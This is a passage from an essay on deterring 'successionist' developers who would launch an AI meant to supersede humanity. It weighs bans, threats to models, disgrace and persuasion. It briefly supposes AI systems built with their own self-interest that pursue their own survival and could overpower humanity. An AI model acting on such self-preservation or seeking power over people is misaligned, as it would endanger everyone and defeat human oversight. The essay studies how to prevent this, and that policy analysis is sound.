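Threats to AI development have already produced some political backlash. Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, writes that effective accelerationism formed in reaction to calls to slow AI down. He quotes Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but was held back. Anyone who believes this will see a moratorium as an attack on the sick and may think they have a duty to resist it.

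The resistance has since become better funded. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives, including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI and oppose those who don't. That November it named Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill, as its first target. The donors have obvious commercial motives, and nothing suggests that they want humanity replaced. But because a rich industry would fight a ban anyway, a successionist would not need a movement of his own to oppose it.

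Some opponents of regulation also hope to move out of its reach. Vox describes investors' plans for new cities or even countries run by companies, and for colonies in space. For now, moving would be a weak defence against a determined state, because a data centre on an island would still need imported chips and a lot of power, and would have no army to protect it.

There is no public evidence that any successionist has hurried a project because of a threatened ban, but companies have hurried in similar circumstances. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered $5 billion of chips from the American manufacturer Nvidia, partly because they feared tighter export controls. Threatening a ban could likewise hasten the launch it is meant to prevent. Suppose a developer thinks that the state has a 40% chance of stopping him in time if he launches now. He puts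 his overall chance of success at 58% if he launches and 60% if he waits, so he prefers to wait. The state then announces a permanent ban that will take effect in a year, and he lowers his estimate for waiting to 50%. Now he prefers to launch before the ban begins, although the state is just as likely to stop him as before. A government that plans a ban should therefore secure the chips and data centres before it announces the date.

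### No headquarters and no shrine

Successionists have no organisation that a state could threaten to destroy. They meet at symposia, argue online and work for companies with other aims. Nor could a democracy lawfully suppress them for their opinions. In the United States, the constitution protects even people who advocate breaking the law, unless they are inciting others to break it imminently. A government could threaten the companies that employ successionists, for instance with losing their licence if an employee tampers with a model. That loss would hurt an employee who regards the company as a tool less than it would hurt managers and shareholders, who have reason to prevent the tampering.

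They also have no holy place, although some of them talk about AI in religious terms. Verdon has called effective accelerationism a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence, according to Vox. Samuel told The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, that successionism borrows old religious ideas about salvation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes Way of the Future, a religion begun in 2015 for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Its founder, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, closed it a few years later.

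Threatening a data centre would be less effective than threatening a shrine, because nobody minds which building the computers are in. Threatening a particular model might work better. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users grieved as if they had lost a friend, and the company restored it to paying customers within days. A developer who considered a system the first member of a better species might feel even more strongly about it. A state that held the only copy could threaten to delete it.

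Threatening to destroy an AI system to deter its admirer would be a strange kind of hostage-taking. If the system were not conscious, the admirer would be protecting something that could not fulfil his hopes. If it were conscious, the state would be threatening to kill an innocent being because of what a human might do. The threat would also confirm the successionists' complaint that people treat digital minds as property, and it would fail as soon as anyone copied the system.

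### Disgrace, and who would be left to remember

Successionists worry about their reputations. According to Vox, the guests in New York wanted anonymity because they knew their view was taboo. But so far the taboo seems to have affected what they say in public more than what they believe, and it makes people with dangerous intentions harder to identify.

Threatening disgrace works less well against someone who plans to replace humanity, because he will be disgraced only if he fails. If the launch succeeds, there may be nobody left whose opinion matters to him. The developer in the example thinks he has a 70% chance of success if nobody stops him, so he would discount even a terrible disgrace by more than two thirds. The more confident he is, the less the threat deters him. It should have more effect on the people he needs, such as engineers, investors and suppliers, because most of them expect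 to keep living among humans.

The case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui suggests how such threats might work. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and told a conference in Hong Kong that he was proud of it. Scientists around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. For several years afterwards no other scientist announced such a birth. Condemnation may have deterred others, but so may the prison sentence, the technical difficulty or concern for the children. He had evidently misjudged how other scientists would react, so they might have done better to make their disapproval unmistakable beforehand.

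The online essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests another reason why reputation might matter. It argues that people who build AI while fearing the results feel a painful tension, and that successionism is one of several beliefs that relieve it by casting them as heroes on "the right side of history". This explanation is plausible, though the essay gives no data to support it. If the explanation is right, public contempt would threaten the heroic self-image that makes the belief attractive. But contempt could also increase the tension, and some people might then hold the belief more firmly.

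Threatening such a developer's legacy has the same weakness, unless he expects humans to survive alongside the AI successor. If only AIs remain, a worthy successor might still condemn him for risking billions of lives to create it. That possibility might trouble him, but a state can't use it as a threat because no state can promise or prevent the condemnation.

The desire for credit can also make him harder to deter by threatening the vision, because waiting is worth less to him if other people might build the successors. Suppose that half of the 60% chance he gets by waiting comes from successors that others would build, and that he values these half as much as his own. Waiting is then worth as much to him as a 45% chance of success with his own successors, and *q* must exceed 5/6 before he holds back.

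### Bengio's proposal

When Lovely asked Bengio about the views of Page and Sutton, Bengio replied that they wanted to play dice with humanity's future, and that "this should be criminalized". Asked what he would outlaw, he named attempts to create AIs that have "their own self-interest by design" and can overpower humanity. He compared such a ban to laws against human cloning.

Such a law would avoid some of the faults of a general halt. It concerns what people build, so Sutton could keep recommending succession in lectures, and researchers could keep working on medical software. But prosecutors would have trouble with the words "by design", because a company could accidentally create a system that pursues its own survival, or claim that it had. Reckless competition might produce the same danger without anyone committing the crime. A broader law could also cover recklessness, but it would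 apply to many more people who reject succession.

The proposal relies on ordinary punishment as a deterrent, which a fanatic would accept, and prison is no threat to someone who expects the launch to end human government. Its main use would be before the launch, when police could investigate preparations, courts could order a company to hand over its computers, and an accountant or engineer who helped would risk prison for a project that might never succeed. Trager and Zagorcheva recommended the same approach to terrorist plots. Each helper who refuses or informs makes an attempt less likely to succeed and gives the state more time to stop it.

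### The argument that haste would ruin the successor

Someone might also persuade the developer to wait without threatening him, in which case no government would have to find his data centre or convince him of its resolve. A researcher could show him that his system probably isn't conscious, or that its values would decay once it began to modify itself. If he accepted this and lowered his estimate of the chance of success after an unopposed launch from 70% to 55%, he would wait even if *q* were zero.

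This is persuasion, because nobody proposes to harm anything he values. The argument is about what the launch itself would do, whereas a threat is about what the state will do to his project if he launches. The state has to keep a threat believable for as long as the danger lasts, but an argument continues to work after the state stops watching, provided he still believes it. The argument also has to be sound. If research later suggested that the system was conscious and kind, an honest adviser would have to tell him so, and he would have less reason to wait.

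Yudkowsky's history shows that people can change their minds on this subject without being threatened. Lovely recounts that Yudkowsky published a manifesto at seventeen demanding a digital superintelligence to solve humanity's problems, but came to fear the idea over the following decade as he realised that great intelligence would not automatically make a machine good. But persuasion can also backfire. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the development of human-level AI, partly because his warnings had interested other people in building it.

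The argument that haste could produce an unworthy successor works best on people like Faggella, who already say that such a successor would be a catastrophe. It gives an accelerationist less reason to wait if he trusts competition to improve whatever he launches. It gives no reason to wait to someone who wants human extinction for its own sake, because he doesn't need the successor to be worthy.
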